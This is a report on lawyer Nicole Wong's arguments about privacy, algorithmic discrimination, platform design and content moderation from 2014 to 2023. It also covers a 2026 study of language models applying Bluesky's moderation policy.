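# Nicole Wong's arguments for democratic values in AI and technology governance

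## Wong's career and the White House review of big data, 2014

Nicole Wong is a lawyer who specialises in internet speech and privacy. She represented media companies, worked for Google and Twitter, and served in the White House in 2013 and 2014. Since then she has argued in talks, interviews and short essays about who should set the rules for technology that runs on personal data. She has published no systematic theory, so any account of her overall position has to be reconstructed from statements she made at different times. This report uses "democratic values" to mean free expression, privacy, equal treatment, and public accountability for those who hold power over technology, but Wong does not group them this way herself.

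Wong took degrees in law and journalism at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *White House Privacy Officer Is Keynote Speaker for Carnegie Mellon's Data Privacy* (2014). She then practised First Amendment law, which covers freedom of speech and the press. Albright Stonebridge Group's *Nicole Wong* lists her as a partner at the firm Perkins Coie from 1997 to 2004, and her clients in private practice included the Los Angeles Times, Disney, Yahoo! and Amazon. From 2004 to 2011 she worked at Google, where she became deputy general counsel responsible for products and regulation, according to her biography in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nicole Wong*. There she had to decide which posts, videos or search results the company would remove, restrict or leave up. This work, now called content moderation, earned her the nickname "the Decider". She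 became Twitter's legal director for products in November 2012 and moved to the White House in June 2013.

Barack Obama created the post of US chief technology officer in 2009 to help the government use technology to meet its goals more efficiently, according to Lenny Letter's *The Lenny Interview*. Wong was one of the deputies, responsible for privacy and internet policy. When her selection was reported, ITIF (2013), a Washington think tank on technology policy, expected her to oversee privacy operations and advise the president. Carnegie Mellon's announcement called her the White House's first chief privacy officer, which was not her formal title. She seems to have had doubts about such a role. In her first public speech in office, according to *White House's Wong* from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, she suggested that a top-down federal "privacy czar" might not be the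 best solution and that she wanted privacy specialists inside the agencies instead.

### The 90-day review

Obama ordered the review on 17 January 2014, in a speech about reforming US signals intelligence, the interception of electronic communications. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) systems analyst, had disclosed how much phone and email data the agency gathered. Companies and other parts of government used the same technology, as Sullivan (2014) reported for the Associated Press in *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans*. Obama therefore asked his counsellor John Podesta to spend 90 days reviewing its uses outside spying.

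In *Privacy Workshop to Explore "Big Data" Opportunities, Challenges* (2014), Wong defined big data as data sets "so massive, diverse, or complex" that ordinary tools for collecting, keeping and studying records are inadequate. The arguments that follow depend more on how such data is collected and analysed, often to predict or rank people's behaviour, than on its size.

Podesta's working group included the secretaries of commerce and energy and the president's science and economic advisers. The White House held three university conferences with academic partners, took in 76 written comments and ran an online survey that drew 24,092 responses. (Anyone could answer, so the survey is no measure of national opinion.) On 1 May 2014 the group published its findings as the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), with six recommendations:

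- The Commerce Department should consult on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had issued in 2012, and draft a law from it.
- Congress should pass a single national standard for reporting data breaches, to replace a patchwork of 47 state laws.
- Federal agencies should extend the Privacy Act of 1974 to foreigners where practicable, or give them comparable protection.
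- The government should ensure that data collected in schools serves educational purposes.
- Civil rights and consumer protection agencies should build the technical expertise to spot discriminatory effects of data analysis, and plan how to investigate violations.
- Congress should amend the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 so that digital content gets the same protection as its physical equivalent.

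The review's recommendations were not binding, as Sullivan and Pace (2014) noted in *White House seeks stronger privacy laws for big data*. Many were also familiar, but WilmerHale's note to clients, *White House "Big Data" Report Calls for New Privacy, Data Breach Legislation*, identified the attention to discrimination in housing and employment as the new direction.

According to Sullivan, that concern had also surprised the White House when it came up in meetings with business leaders and advocates. In their covering letter, Podesta and four colleagues told Obama that big data could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health, education and the marketplace. The danger they described comes from scores that are not regulated as credit reports are. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person denied a loan because of a credit report has a right to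 be told so, to see the file and to correct errors, and race may not count towards creditworthiness. By 2014 data companies were also selling marketing scores that rated people on ability to pay, job security and suitability as a tenant, among other things. The working group warned that such a score could affect someone's chance of a home or a job much as a credit score does, but without the same rights.

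Many of these products were black boxes, meaning that people could see the outputs but could not inspect the reasons for them. A person who lost a flat because of a bad score might never learn that the score existed.

### How an address can stand in for race

Civil rights leaders gave the reviewers the example of employers who map where job applicants live and rate them on it, particularly for low-paid service jobs. Employers may do this without ill intent, because someone with a long commute may quit sooner and hiring a replacement costs money. Evolv, a San Francisco company that sold workforce analysis, had reported in 2013 that employees living within five miles of work had the longest median tenure.

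A hypothetical example shows how this becomes algorithmic discrimination, which is unequal treatment of a group by an automated system, whether or not anyone intended it. A suburban warehouse has 200 applicants, 100 white and 100 Black. Of these, 70 white applicants and 30 Black applicants live within five miles. The employer's software calculates from past workers' addresses and leaving dates that 70% of those who lived within five miles stayed a year, compared with 60% of those who lived farther away. It then ranks the new applicants by distance, and the employer interviews the nearest 100.

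As a result, 70% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants get interviews. The data doesn't record race, and two applicants who live the same distance away get the same score whatever their race. The software has learned something true about commuting, but the housing pattern makes the interview rates differ by race.

The rule also wrongly rejects more Black applicants than white applicants. If the 60% figure holds for both groups, 42 of the 70 Black applicants the employer passes over would have stayed the year, compared with 18 of the 30 white applicants. If people on low pay cannot afford to live near the warehouse, ranking applicants by distance also partly ranks them by wealth, though nobody has asked about it.

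Favouring applicants who live near the job disadvantages people in poor neighbourhoods only when the jobs are far away. The same rule would help them if the employer were in a city centre close to their homes, which is why the advocates tied their worry to jobs moving to the suburbs. A system that scores the neighbourhood itself can disadvantage them wherever the job is, because each applicant's score depends on their neighbours' records. That is closer to redlining, in which banks drew lines around districts where they would not lend, shutting out African-Americans, Latinos, Asians and Jews. The working group made this comparison, describing new worries that companies could "digitally redline" unwanted customers, employees, tenants or borrowers.

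The advocates could not give Sullivan specific cases of any of this happening. Evolv's figures make the employer's motive believable but do not show that anyone lost a job over an address. The working group had firmer evidence on related problems. Some retailers had based online discounts on customers' estimated location, giving bigger ones to people in richer areas, possibly because poorer areas had fewer competing shops. A 2009 evaluation found that E-Verify, the federal system for checking the right to work, wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens at the first attempt. A later evaluation found that initial mismatches had fallen by 60% for citizens and 30% for non-citizens, so the system improved for both groups, but the relative gap between them widened.

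Acxiom, a large data broker, objected that regulators should not "go after the data itself". Its chief privacy officer told Sullivan that the company screened its clients, that marketing categories could help reach communities in need, and that enforcement should target "the people engaged in bad practices". This is a fair reply when someone uses data to prey on the poor, but it is weaker in the warehouse case, where the manager may only want staff who stay. Finding the harm there requires comparing outcomes between groups, and the fifth recommendation was that agencies acquire the skill to do that.

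### What Wong did and what she said

The report's appendix names Wong, R. David Edelman, Christopher Kirchhoff and Kristina Costa as its "principal staff authors" but does not say who wrote which parts. FCW's *Nicole Wong leaving OSTP* (2014), a trade-press story on her departure that August, credited her with "lead authorship", while a critic writing the week after the report was published took Podesta to be the main author. The appendix is the best evidence, and it supports the view that Wong did a large share of the drafting. It does not justify attributing the findings to her, since Podesta led the review, and he and four other senior officials signed the letter to the president.

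Wong's public role was to run the consultation. She announced the workshops in February, gave the keynote at the public session in New York on 17 March, and welcomed participants to the Berkeley conference on values and governance on 1 April. In *Join the Conversation on Big Data and Privacy* (2014), she invited written comments and echoed Podesta's point that the discussion should not stay within Washington or academia. She wrote that the subject "demands a robust, public conversation" about how to gain the benefits of big data while protecting "privacy and other values".

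Wong spoke about the review at Carnegie Mellon on 29 January, less than two weeks after it began. Government Technology's *Addressing Challenges Facing the Need for Big Data* quotes her as saying she could not recall a time in more than 18 years when the government had faced more scrutiny over its use of data. She told the audience not to expect a "silver technology bullet", since companies collect data on too many kinds of device and "no innovator wants to be locked into a universal privacy seat belt". She wanted agreement on the question first, saying "We need to figure out what we're trying to protect".

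Wong's clearest statement on discrimination while in office was the White House's *Big Data, Open Data & the Federal Agencies*, which she wrote with Nick Sinai, another deputy chief technology officer. It was about a June 2014 meeting of 40 federal departments and agencies. They said the meeting focused on opening up government data while protecting privacy and "preventing the use of data to discriminate against vulnerable populations". In 2015, after leaving government, she sat on a panel on the same subject at the South by Southwest festival. The programme, SXSW's *Data Discrimination*, listed questions such as whether retailers might use profiles to discriminate by age, race and income. She plainly thought the problem worth pursuing, but her statements from 2014 are mostly about procedure and do not set out a theory of what makes an algorithm unfair.

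### The critics and the follow-up reports

Civil rights groups broadly welcomed the report's attention to discrimination. In *Where the White House "Big Data" Report Falls Short*, written for the site techPresident, McKenzie (2014) collected complaints that the report was naively optimistic about big data, leaned towards industry and recommended too little. The journalist Marcy Wheeler called the report "rather breathless". Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the New America Foundation thought it put innovation and growth ahead of concerns about privacy and discrimination. Joseph Turow, who had written a book on the advertising industry, said it "nods to all the right stakeholders except the public".

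On publication day, White House officials described the review in *FACT SHEET* (2014) as "fundamentally a scoping exercise" that was never meant to produce a comprehensive policy. This answers the criticism that the review was incomplete better than the criticism that it favoured industry. The working group did consult the public, but its web survey let people express worry without giving them a role in writing the recommendations. Its proposal on data brokers was also weak by the group's own evidence. It urged the industry to build a common website where consumers could opt out of certain marketing uses, after observing that only a tiny fraction of people used or understood the advertising industry's existing opt-out icon.

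Critics also disagreed with the group about consent. Privacy practice had long relied on companies telling people what they collect and people agreeing to it. The working group suggested relying more on "responsible use", which means holding companies to account for what they do with data. In *An Important Review of Big Data* (2014), the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, judged the report good overall but was uneasy about loosening consent. The group had also floated the idea of sorting information into kinds that companies may or may not collect. Turow replied that no such sorting would work, because harmless pieces of information can add up to a damaging profile. The warehouse case supports the working group's emphasis on use. An applicant gives her address willingly, and nobody would ban employers from asking for it, so only a rule about what the employer then does with it would help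 her.

The ACLU objected mainly that the report hardly mentioned the NSA. The administration was reviewing surveillance separately, but the ACLU doubted that people would trust any system of data collection while the national security loopholes remained.

Wong left on 15 August 2014, before the follow-up reports. The first, published in February 2015, mostly described progress. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* summarises it. The report included a budget request with $17 million for data science pilots, partly to build expertise on discriminatory outcomes. That month the White House also proposed a consumer privacy bill. Dipayan Ghosh, a former White House staffer, recalled in Multichannel News' *Going Public on Privacy* that a companion bill on student privacy won support from both parties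 but did not advance.

The 2016 report contributed more to the analysis. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*, officials distinguished faults in the input data, such as outdated or unrepresentative records, from faults in the algorithm itself. They also called for ways for people to correct their data and appeal decisions. Correcting data would not help the warehouse applicant, whose address is accurate, but an appeal might if the reviewer could set aside the distance score.

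In March 2016, Wong was still unsure what the law should do. She told a South by Southwest panel on data ethics that "we don't know what to regulate, we don't know how to regulate it", according to IAPP's *SXSW panelists discuss data ethics in the digital age*. She added that regulation might not even be the best tool and that "we don't know our end goals". She later called for a federal privacy law.

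## The case for changing what online services are designed to do, 2017 to 2020

In April 2017, Wong joined the board of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, and she later chaired the board. The dangers she named when she joined came mainly from governments. In *Why I'm joining the Mozilla Board*, she wrote that it was a hard time to protect the internet from "national and global trends toward authoritarianism, censorship and surveillance". She hoped Mozilla would make products that "really put users first", but she did not say that other companies' products were part of the threat.

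Seventeen months later she did say so, to the journalist Kara Swisher. The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2018) dates the podcast episode 12 September. According to the full transcript, Recode's *Full Q&A* (2018), they spoke the day before Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter were due to testify in Congress.

### From moderation to design

Wong started from a complaint about content moderation. At Google she could spend a day on a difficult post and ask colleagues in India, for example, what it meant there. She had heard that reviewers now got four or five seconds, and said, "You are gonna get so many mistakes doing that." Facebook was also applying one set of rules to countries where the same post could mean very different things. A contractor in the Philippines might review a post that an American wrote and people in Turkey saw. Wong asked whether it was time for "a slow food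 movement for the Internet"; she did not propose a better rulebook.

In her 2021 essay for the Knight Foundation, Wong explained her comparison with Slow Food, a movement that began in Italy in the 1980s, as a call to "demand a change in the norms and values of what we consume". IndieWeb, a community that promotes independent websites, lists essays on a "slow web" from 2010 and 2012, and Cheng's *The Slow Web* had already made the comparison with Slow Food. IndieWeb uses the term for sites that let people go at their own pace, while Wong was more concerned with what services reward.

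When Swisher asked how this would work, Wong described what she called pillars, the few aims a service is designed to maximise. She said that when she joined Google in 2004, the pillars of search were comprehensiveness, relevance and speed. She thought the engineer Matt Cutts might have put it that way, but doubted that anyone used the word "pillars". With the arrival of social networks and behavioural advertising, which targets people according to what they do online, she said the pillars became personalisation, engagement and speed.

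Wong distinguished personalisation from relevance. Users can tell when a search result is not relevant because it fails to answer their question, but a personalised feed offers "more stuff that you like" when they have not asked a question. She described engagement as "what keeps you here", and said everyone now knew that this was "the most outrageous thing you can find".

She argued that since companies had changed the pillars once, they could change them again. For the new pillars, she chose "accuracy, authenticity and context". She accepted that without speed as a pillar, Black Lives Matter and the 2011 protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square might have had "a little bit more trouble getting off the ground quickly". People might also have heard later about Ferguson, the Missouri town where a police shooting led to protests in 2014.

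Wong did not define the new pillars in the interview or the 2021 essay, or say how to weigh them against each other. Another story she told Swisher gives some idea of what context could mean. When Google ran a censored search engine in China, it put a notice at the bottom of the page if the government had made it withhold results, so users knew that something was missing.

### Five posts ranked two ways

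The following example is invented and is not Wong's. Police fire tear gas at a protest in a small city, and a service has five posts about it to show a resident. The service predicts how many interactions each post will draw per 100 views. It also gives each post 0 to 2 points on each of Wong's pillars. Here accuracy means the claims are true, authenticity means the account and images are what they seem, and context means the post explains what happened and when.

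| Post | Interactions per 100 views | Accuracy | Authenticity | Context | Total | Rank by engagement | Rank by pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour of a death, from a fake account | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bystander's video, not yet checked | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neighbour's angry opinion, partly right | 18 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Local newspaper's report | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
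| City's list of closed roads | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The rumour falls from first to last and the newspaper report rises from fourth to first, as Wong wants. Although the bystander's video is genuine, it drops from second to fourth because nobody has confirmed it yet. Once someone does, its total rises to 4 and it moves up to third. Wong accepted this delay when she mentioned Ferguson. It hurts the bystander more than the newspaper, which can supply its own context and is already well known.

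### How much engagement explains

Wong was too confident if she meant that engagement-driven design had been shown to damage society. In *Governance not moderation remarks at the trust and safety research conference*, the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2022) described a study of social media researchers that he and colleagues carried out in 2020 and 2021. None of the participants believed they had the data to answer key questions about social media's effects on individuals and society.

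Elsewhere in the interview, Wong refused to blame technology or Russian disinformation for the 2016 US election result, pointing out that 63 million people had voted for Donald Trump knowing what he was like. But she agreed that Facebook could have been one influence among many. In the 2021 essay, she noted that Americans' trust in government had fallen from a peak of 77% in 1964 to 24%, and that most of the decline came before social media.

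Her case for new pillars could still hold if she claimed only that ranking by engagement shows people more inflammatory posts than ranking by something else would. The five posts cannot prove this because their scores are made up. Companies can test it on their own services, but outside researchers mostly can't.

### Who would judge accuracy

Wong did not say who would do the scoring, but her other views rule out leaving it to machines. She was bothered that Mark Zuckerberg had kept telling Congress that AI would deal with bad content. She thought AI could help, but that if companies used it poorly, "we will replicate all the mistakes we're currently making". She also thought a person had to look at content about the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, or at child sexual abuse material, because otherwise "you have delegated your morality to a machine and that is wrong".

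People cannot check everything, though. Battery's 2019 summary of a podcast with Wong, *Talking Tech Regulation, Privacy and Free Speech with "The Decider", Nicole Wong*, says that more than 500 hours of video are uploaded to YouTube every minute. More than 30,000 people would have to be watching at every moment to see it all at normal speed. A service could instead hold back only the posts that are spreading fast until a person has looked at them. That would fit with giving up speed as a pillar, but Wong did not propose it.

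Users could also rate each other. The review site Epinions tried this, and its co-founder Nirav Tolia discussed the results with the law professor Eric Goldman in *Previewing the "Lessons from the First Internet Ages" Symposium*. Members traded trust ratings as favours. When the site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, reviewers formed groups to read each other's work. If an accuracy score determined how many people saw a post, it would encourage the same behaviour.

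Wong opposed making everyone prove who they are, the obvious way to ensure authenticity. She called mandatory verification and blanket bans on types of content "authoritarian government tools", and warned that China, Russia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia would demand whatever American companies built. She wanted companies to label bots instead, so that people know whether they are dealing with a human. This is the most practical proposal in the interview, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what is true.

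Any company that scores accuracy will also face accusations of political bias. Swisher raised Republican complaints that Google and Facebook suppressed conservatives, and both women dismissed them. Wong said the ranking was "algorithmically-based" and that "No one's got time" to favour one side. This reasonably answers the charge that employees skew the results by hand, but it does not show that the results are fair. An algorithm can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it, as the 2014 White House review had warned.

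Wong had made a similar point herself on a 2015 panel, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare rebroadcast as *From West Wing to West Coast* (2022). She said that people worried about their data often wanted fair treatment more than privacy, and that nobody had yet worked out "what it means to build algorithms that are responsible". In 2018 she did not use the term "black box" or ask companies to explain their rankings to users. Her 2021 essay suggests why she might not have prioritised this. She thought it good for companies to be more open about how they handle complaints, but said this would not "fundamentally change the product". Explaining how a service is designed to maximise engagement would likewise not change the design.

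### Why a company would change

Swisher asked whether the companies were thinking along these lines. "I have no idea," Wong replied. "I hope they are." In the example above, the top post under her pillars draws 9 interactions per 100 views instead of 30, a fall of 70%. A company whose advertising income depends on users' attention would have to give up some of that income. Wong also told Swisher she could not imagine a company delaying a launch until it understood the ethical consequences.

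Some companies have accepted slower growth. Tolia, who also co-founded the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, told Goldman that the company checked people's addresses before letting them in, kept its pages out of search engines and stopped membership from spreading between neighbourhoods. When LinkedIn launched its publishing platform, it let only 150 prominent people write for the first 17 months, so that they could set the tone. These firms sold trust and professional reputation, so friction may have suited them better than it would suit a general social network. It also didn't prevent racial profiling on Nextdoor, which Tolia said disturbed him more than anything else on the site.

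The Slow Food comparison implies that consumers could push companies to change. A 2025 essay from FASPE, a professional ethics programme, draws the same comparison but puts the responsibility on designers. According to the essay, companies build notifications and autoplay to be habit-forming. If so, the people most affected by engagement-driven design may be badly placed to demand something else.

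By 2021 Wong had more to say about how online services are funded. She mentioned Twitter's prompts before retweeting and Facebook's experiments with hiding like counts, but doubted that such features would last while companies depended on advertising. As alternatives she cited Zuckerman's work on publicly supported online spaces, and a proposal from the advocacy group Free Press and others to tax services that carry targeted advertising and spend the money on public media and local journalism. She offered these only as illustrations. They could fund services built on different pillars, but they give Facebook little reason to adopt those pillars itself.

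### What government could do

Legislators could try to force the change, but free speech law is an obstacle. Chris Cox co-wrote Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. In Goldman's summary, Cox holds that the First Amendment protects even politically biased moderation. This is a former legislator's opinion, not a court ruling, and it does not directly address ranking by engagement. If he is right, a law that made companies rank by accuracy would be hard to defend, because officials would need their own test of truth and would be telling private companies which lawful speech to promote. A tax or a limit on the use of personal data would be easier to defend, because officials would not be telling companies what to promote.

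Wong is a First Amendment lawyer, but she did not explain how a law could require online services to follow her pillars. She told Swisher that these services were neither media companies nor a "dumb pipe", and that the law might need a new category for them. In 2021 she called for laws to restrain large companies, punish exploitative practices and help new competitors. She also warned that some proposals on removing content resembled "the blunt tools of authoritarian governments".

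Wong did not expect Congress to work any of this out in public hearings. She had testified five times, and thought hearings were good for informing people, putting pressure on executives and keeping companies to a schedule. "You don't create solutions in a hearing," she said, and politicians sometimes used them to assign blame. She wanted lawmakers to agree first on easy cases, such as the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, and then work out which of the hard problems technology companies could not solve.

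Wong said the most important lesson of her time in the White House was that government had too little technical expertise. Officials tended to see technologists as the people who fix the email servers. Companies paid better, and the country had not made people feel that they should serve. She thought that lawmakers' questions had become "way better" in five years, but that the White House had gone backwards. It had no chief technology officer, and by her account nobody there was covering internet policy or cybersecurity.

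Wong had been more hopeful on the 2015 panel. She described how technologists from the private sector had rescued healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website, which then signed up eight million people against a target of seven million. She said policy debates would be more honest if technologists took part. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, partly disagreed. She pointed out that the people in Washington who wanted more internet surveillance already understood the technology very well. This limits what Wong can expect from better staffing, because experts can help a government pursue bad aims as well as good ones.

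In 2019, Wong returned to the threat from authoritarian states in her public work. She had told Swisher that China could build stronger AI because it could collect facial images without consent, and that other countries should agree on acceptable uses. That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made her a co-chair of its Digital Freedom Forum. In the announcement from CNAS (2019), she said that democratic governments and their citizens "must work together to develop new principles and policies" for technology. The following year, CNAS (2020) argued in a report that opposing repressive uses of technology would not be enough and that "democracies must present something better". Wong had made a similar case about social media in 2018.

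## Who should decide about online speech, and why not a machine, 2021 to 2023

Wong's proposal to change what online services maximise did not settle who should rule on disputed posts. She had done that job at Google in the 2000s, making the final decision when users or governments complained, and interviewers on two podcasts later asked her about it. On 9 December 2021 she spoke to the legal scholar Evelyn Douek and to Quinta Jurecic of Lawfare, a site on law and security. Patja, Douek and colleagues (2021) introduced the episode, *Content Moderation's Original 'Decider'*, by pointing out that someone always has to make the final decision.

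Douek interviewed her again for episode four of the podcast *Views on First*, along with Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, launched the podcast on 18 January 2023, so the episode dates from early that year.

Wong told Douek that "the Decider" began as a joke in her department, when people also used the name for President George W. Bush. The law professor Jeffrey Rosen told WNYC Studios that Turkish and Thai officials woke Wong in the middle of the night with demands to remove videos, and that her colleagues gave her the name because they were struck by how much power she had over the answer. The name had become public by November 2008, when PRI (2008) reported that Wong controlled which videos stayed on YouTube and which links appeared in Google's search results.

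### Why Wong wanted written rules

When Rosen visited YouTube, young employees handled most of the users' complaints and passed the difficult ones up to Wong. She told Douek that the rules therefore had to be "understandable and executable by a wide range of people across many continents". She wanted something like legal precedent, in which one decision guides later, similar cases. She also did not want to be woken in the early hours to rule on every minor post.

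Wong acknowledged that clear rules have a drawback. Trolls learn what the rules allow and go right up to the limit, or break the rules and say they were joking. Their target may suffer most of the harm offline, where the company cannot see it.

Rules are also not always enough, as Wong found soon after Google bought YouTube in October 2006 and put her in charge of its moderation policies. In a 2016 interview for Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018), a law review article on how platforms govern speech, she described two videos that appeared on YouTube in late December 2006, shortly after Iraq executed its former president, Saddam Hussein. One was grainy footage of the hanging, and the other showed his corpse in the morgue. Both broke YouTube's guidelines, so a reviewer who only applied the rules would have removed both. Wong and her team kept the hanging because "from a historical perspective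 it had real value". They removed the video of the corpse as "gratuitous violence".

The distinction seems to be that the first video recorded a historical event and the second added only gore. That is reasonable but not obvious, since someone could argue that the corpse was also historical evidence because it proved Hussein was dead. The guidelines could not settle this, so Wong's team had to decide what the ban on violence was for and whether each video deserved an exception.

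In 2007, YouTube removed footage of four men brutally beating another man in a cell, again as gratuitous violence. Wong's team restored it after journalists and protesters explained that the Egyptian activist Wael Abbas had posted it to expose police abuse. The decision depended on who had posted the video and why, which the footage itself didn't show. In June 2009, YouTube kept a video of a dying Iranian protester because of its political significance, and changed its policies and internal guidelines to allow for the exception. Precedent is supposed to work roughly this way, with people making a hard decision once and writing it down for others to apply.

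### Private parks and a public square

Wong, a First Amendment lawyer, told Douek that constantly referring to the First Amendment was "a weird dichotomy" when the platforms are private companies, since the amendment restricts government. "These are all private parks that we're in, not public squares," she said. The owners of Twitter, Facebook and YouTube had chosen to allow a wide range of speech because they thought it made their products more valuable to users.

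Wong concluded that people might be wrong to try to impose the duties of a public square on companies because their services have become so useful. She suggested that perhaps "we should make a policy choice about building a public square" instead. She had told Klonick that choosing a platform's "tone and tenor" was itself a First Amendment right.

Stamos gave a practical reason to agree with her. The First Amendment protects most commercial speech, so a platform that allowed all protected speech would fill up with spam. A street seller can annoy only the people within earshot, while a spammer with automated accounts can reach millions.

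The same argument raises a problem for the public square. If an American public body ran it, the First Amendment would apply, and the operator might have to host much of the spam and abuse that private companies remove. An independent operator with public funding might have more freedom, but it would have to write its own rules, and someone would have to decide the hard cases.

Building an alternative also does little for people who depend on the existing platforms. Rosen pointed out that the platforms' permissive rules happened to suit their business model. If hate speech became bad for business, he said, the companies might change the rules, because they answer to shareholders and not to the Supreme Court. Wong's distinction explains why they are entitled to do this, but it does not show that users have a comparable alternative.

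### Rules made for similar countries

Wong divided the internet's spread into two generations of countries. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, most users lived in North America, Western Europe, Japan and Australia. They were largely white, male and educated, and had similar views on free expression, privacy and the rule of law, so disputes fell within "a pretty narrow band". From around 2007, many more people came online in countries with different laws and expectations, such as Brazil, Russia, India, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Thailand. American lawyers had written the platforms' rules, and Wong said her own First Amendment background had inclined her to leave content up.

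Wong became less sure of that instinct after a dispute in Thailand. In November 2006, the Thai government threatened to block YouTube unless Google removed 20 videos. Some clearly broke YouTube's own terms, but others were edited pictures of the king with feet on his head. Insulting the king could bring up to 15 years in prison. Wong first thought it was "a stupid Photoshop", but then she travelled to Thailand, where people had tears in their eyes as they talked about the insults. When she later told Klonick about the trip, she asked, "Who am I, a U.S. attorney sitting in California to tell them" that the videos would stay. Google blocked the videos within Thailand but left up criticism of the military.

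She took a similar approach when Turkey objected to videos insulting Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the country's founder. Her team studied Turkish law and offered to block only the videos that broke it, and only in Turkey. Turkey later demanded that Google remove them worldwide. Google refused, and Turkey blocked YouTube.

The two cases suggest the principle that a country's law may limit what people see there but not what people see elsewhere, though Wong did not state it as a principle. This stops the strictest government from setting the rules for the world, but it gives weaker protection to dissenters inside the country. The Thais whom Wong met may well have been sincere, but when insulting the king can mean 15 years in prison, a visitor is unlikely to hear from people who disagree. An elected government does not solve the problem either. Stamos said India's government had real popular support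 and was using it to restrict speech in ways he thought completely inappropriate.

But companies cannot ignore such governments. Rosen told PRI that if Google left up material illegal in a country, the authorities could arrest its employees there. Wong recalled protests outside Google's offices in India, and threats of violence, over content that criticised a political and religious organisation.

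### Hard choices and the problem of scale

Wong repeated to Douek her 2018 objection to leaving moral decisions to machines. She wanted people to be sceptical when executives promised that better AI would deal with terrorist content or pornography. She said humans should "wrestle with" hard decisions about content and not "delegate those kind of moral choices to a machine".

Wong did not oppose automated tools. As an outside lawyer, she had once reviewed suspected child sexual abuse images that a client printed and sent her in an envelope. She called the tools that had replaced this manual review "a huge step".

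The obvious objection to having people decide is that there is too much content for them to consider carefully. Douek said that every minute in the third quarter of 2022, Facebook removed about 23,339 pieces of content and YouTube removed about 5,653 channels, videos and comments. The US Supreme Court had decided about 247 First Amendment cases in its whole history.

Stamos said a reviewer in the Philippines might have 30 seconds for each decision. At that speed, Facebook would need about 11,700 people working at every moment to make its removals by hand, or about 49,000 staff on 40-hour weeks. This doesn't include the time needed to review posts that stayed up.

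But Wong asked for people to make only the hard decisions. Stamos estimated that 85% to 90% of moderation work, and perhaps 99%, involves material that everybody agrees about. If 1% of Facebook's removals were hard and each got ten minutes, the company would need about 9,800 reviewers, or about 98,000 if 10% were hard. Whether the company could afford what Wong asked for therefore depends heavily on how many cases count as hard. These figures leave out hard cases in which the post stays up.

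Stamos described a way to divide the work between software and people. If software puts the chance that a post is hate speech at 99%, the company lets the software act. If it puts the chance at 1%, the post goes up. If the chance is around 50%, a person decides.

This saves a lot of labour, but it sends people the cases that the software classifies with low confidence, which may not be the morally hard ones. Software could correctly classify the Egyptian police video as graphic violence with 99% confidence. The hard question was whether to show it anyway, and under Stamos's scheme no person would have considered that until someone appealed.

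Automation can also change the rules. Stamos said that policy staff often propose a new standard, which engineers test on perhaps 10,000 posts. If 20% of the results are false positives, the engineers ask for a simpler rule. People still write the policy, but they limit it to rules the software can apply.

### What newer models can and cannot settle

Wong was sceptical about both "whether AI can do things like that and whether we want them to". Better technology can resolve the first question. Stamos compared the machine learning of the time to an army of five-year-olds, good at sorting a mountain of sweets by colour but unable to build the Taj Mahal. Those systems needed thousands of past decisions to copy. His comparison is out of date because language models can now read a written policy and apply it.

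Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Team members labelled every post by hand, then gave AI models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions with the labels. The table shows results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were harmful, recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flagged, and F1 combines the two.

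| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found far more of the harmful posts than Bluesky did, even though Bluesky uses human moderators as well as software. They also flagged many harmless ones. Only 27 in every 1,000 random posts were harmful. Judging by its scores, Gemini caught about 18 of those 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. These figures are uncertain because the sample had so few harmful posts, but if a service removed everything Gemini flagged, almost half of the posts it removed would be harmless. That is a good reason to have people check the flags, though that reason will weaken as models improve.

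The study also supports Wong's preference for written rules. Detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving the best model past decisions instead worked almost as well (F1 of 0.59) but cost about three times as much. A machine that applies precedent is also limited by the cases it is given. *Case as Judge* (2026), which presents a system that moderates by consulting past cases, reports that the system's performance depends on how accurate, balanced and up to date its collection is. If the collection included the Hussein morgue video but not the Egyptian one, the system would lean towards removing footage of police abuse.

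Some disagreements between models were matters of judgement. Gemma often labelled posts rude that another model, Qwen, labelled safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it. A more capable model might better predict how Bluesky's staff would label a post, but someone still has to decide how much rudeness the service should allow.

Reclaimed slurs raise both of Wong's questions. The model has to be capable of recognising that a speaker is using the word about their own group, and the company has to decide whether its policy permits that use. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats both the policy and the model's adherence to it as open questions that affect "whose speech gets suppressed".

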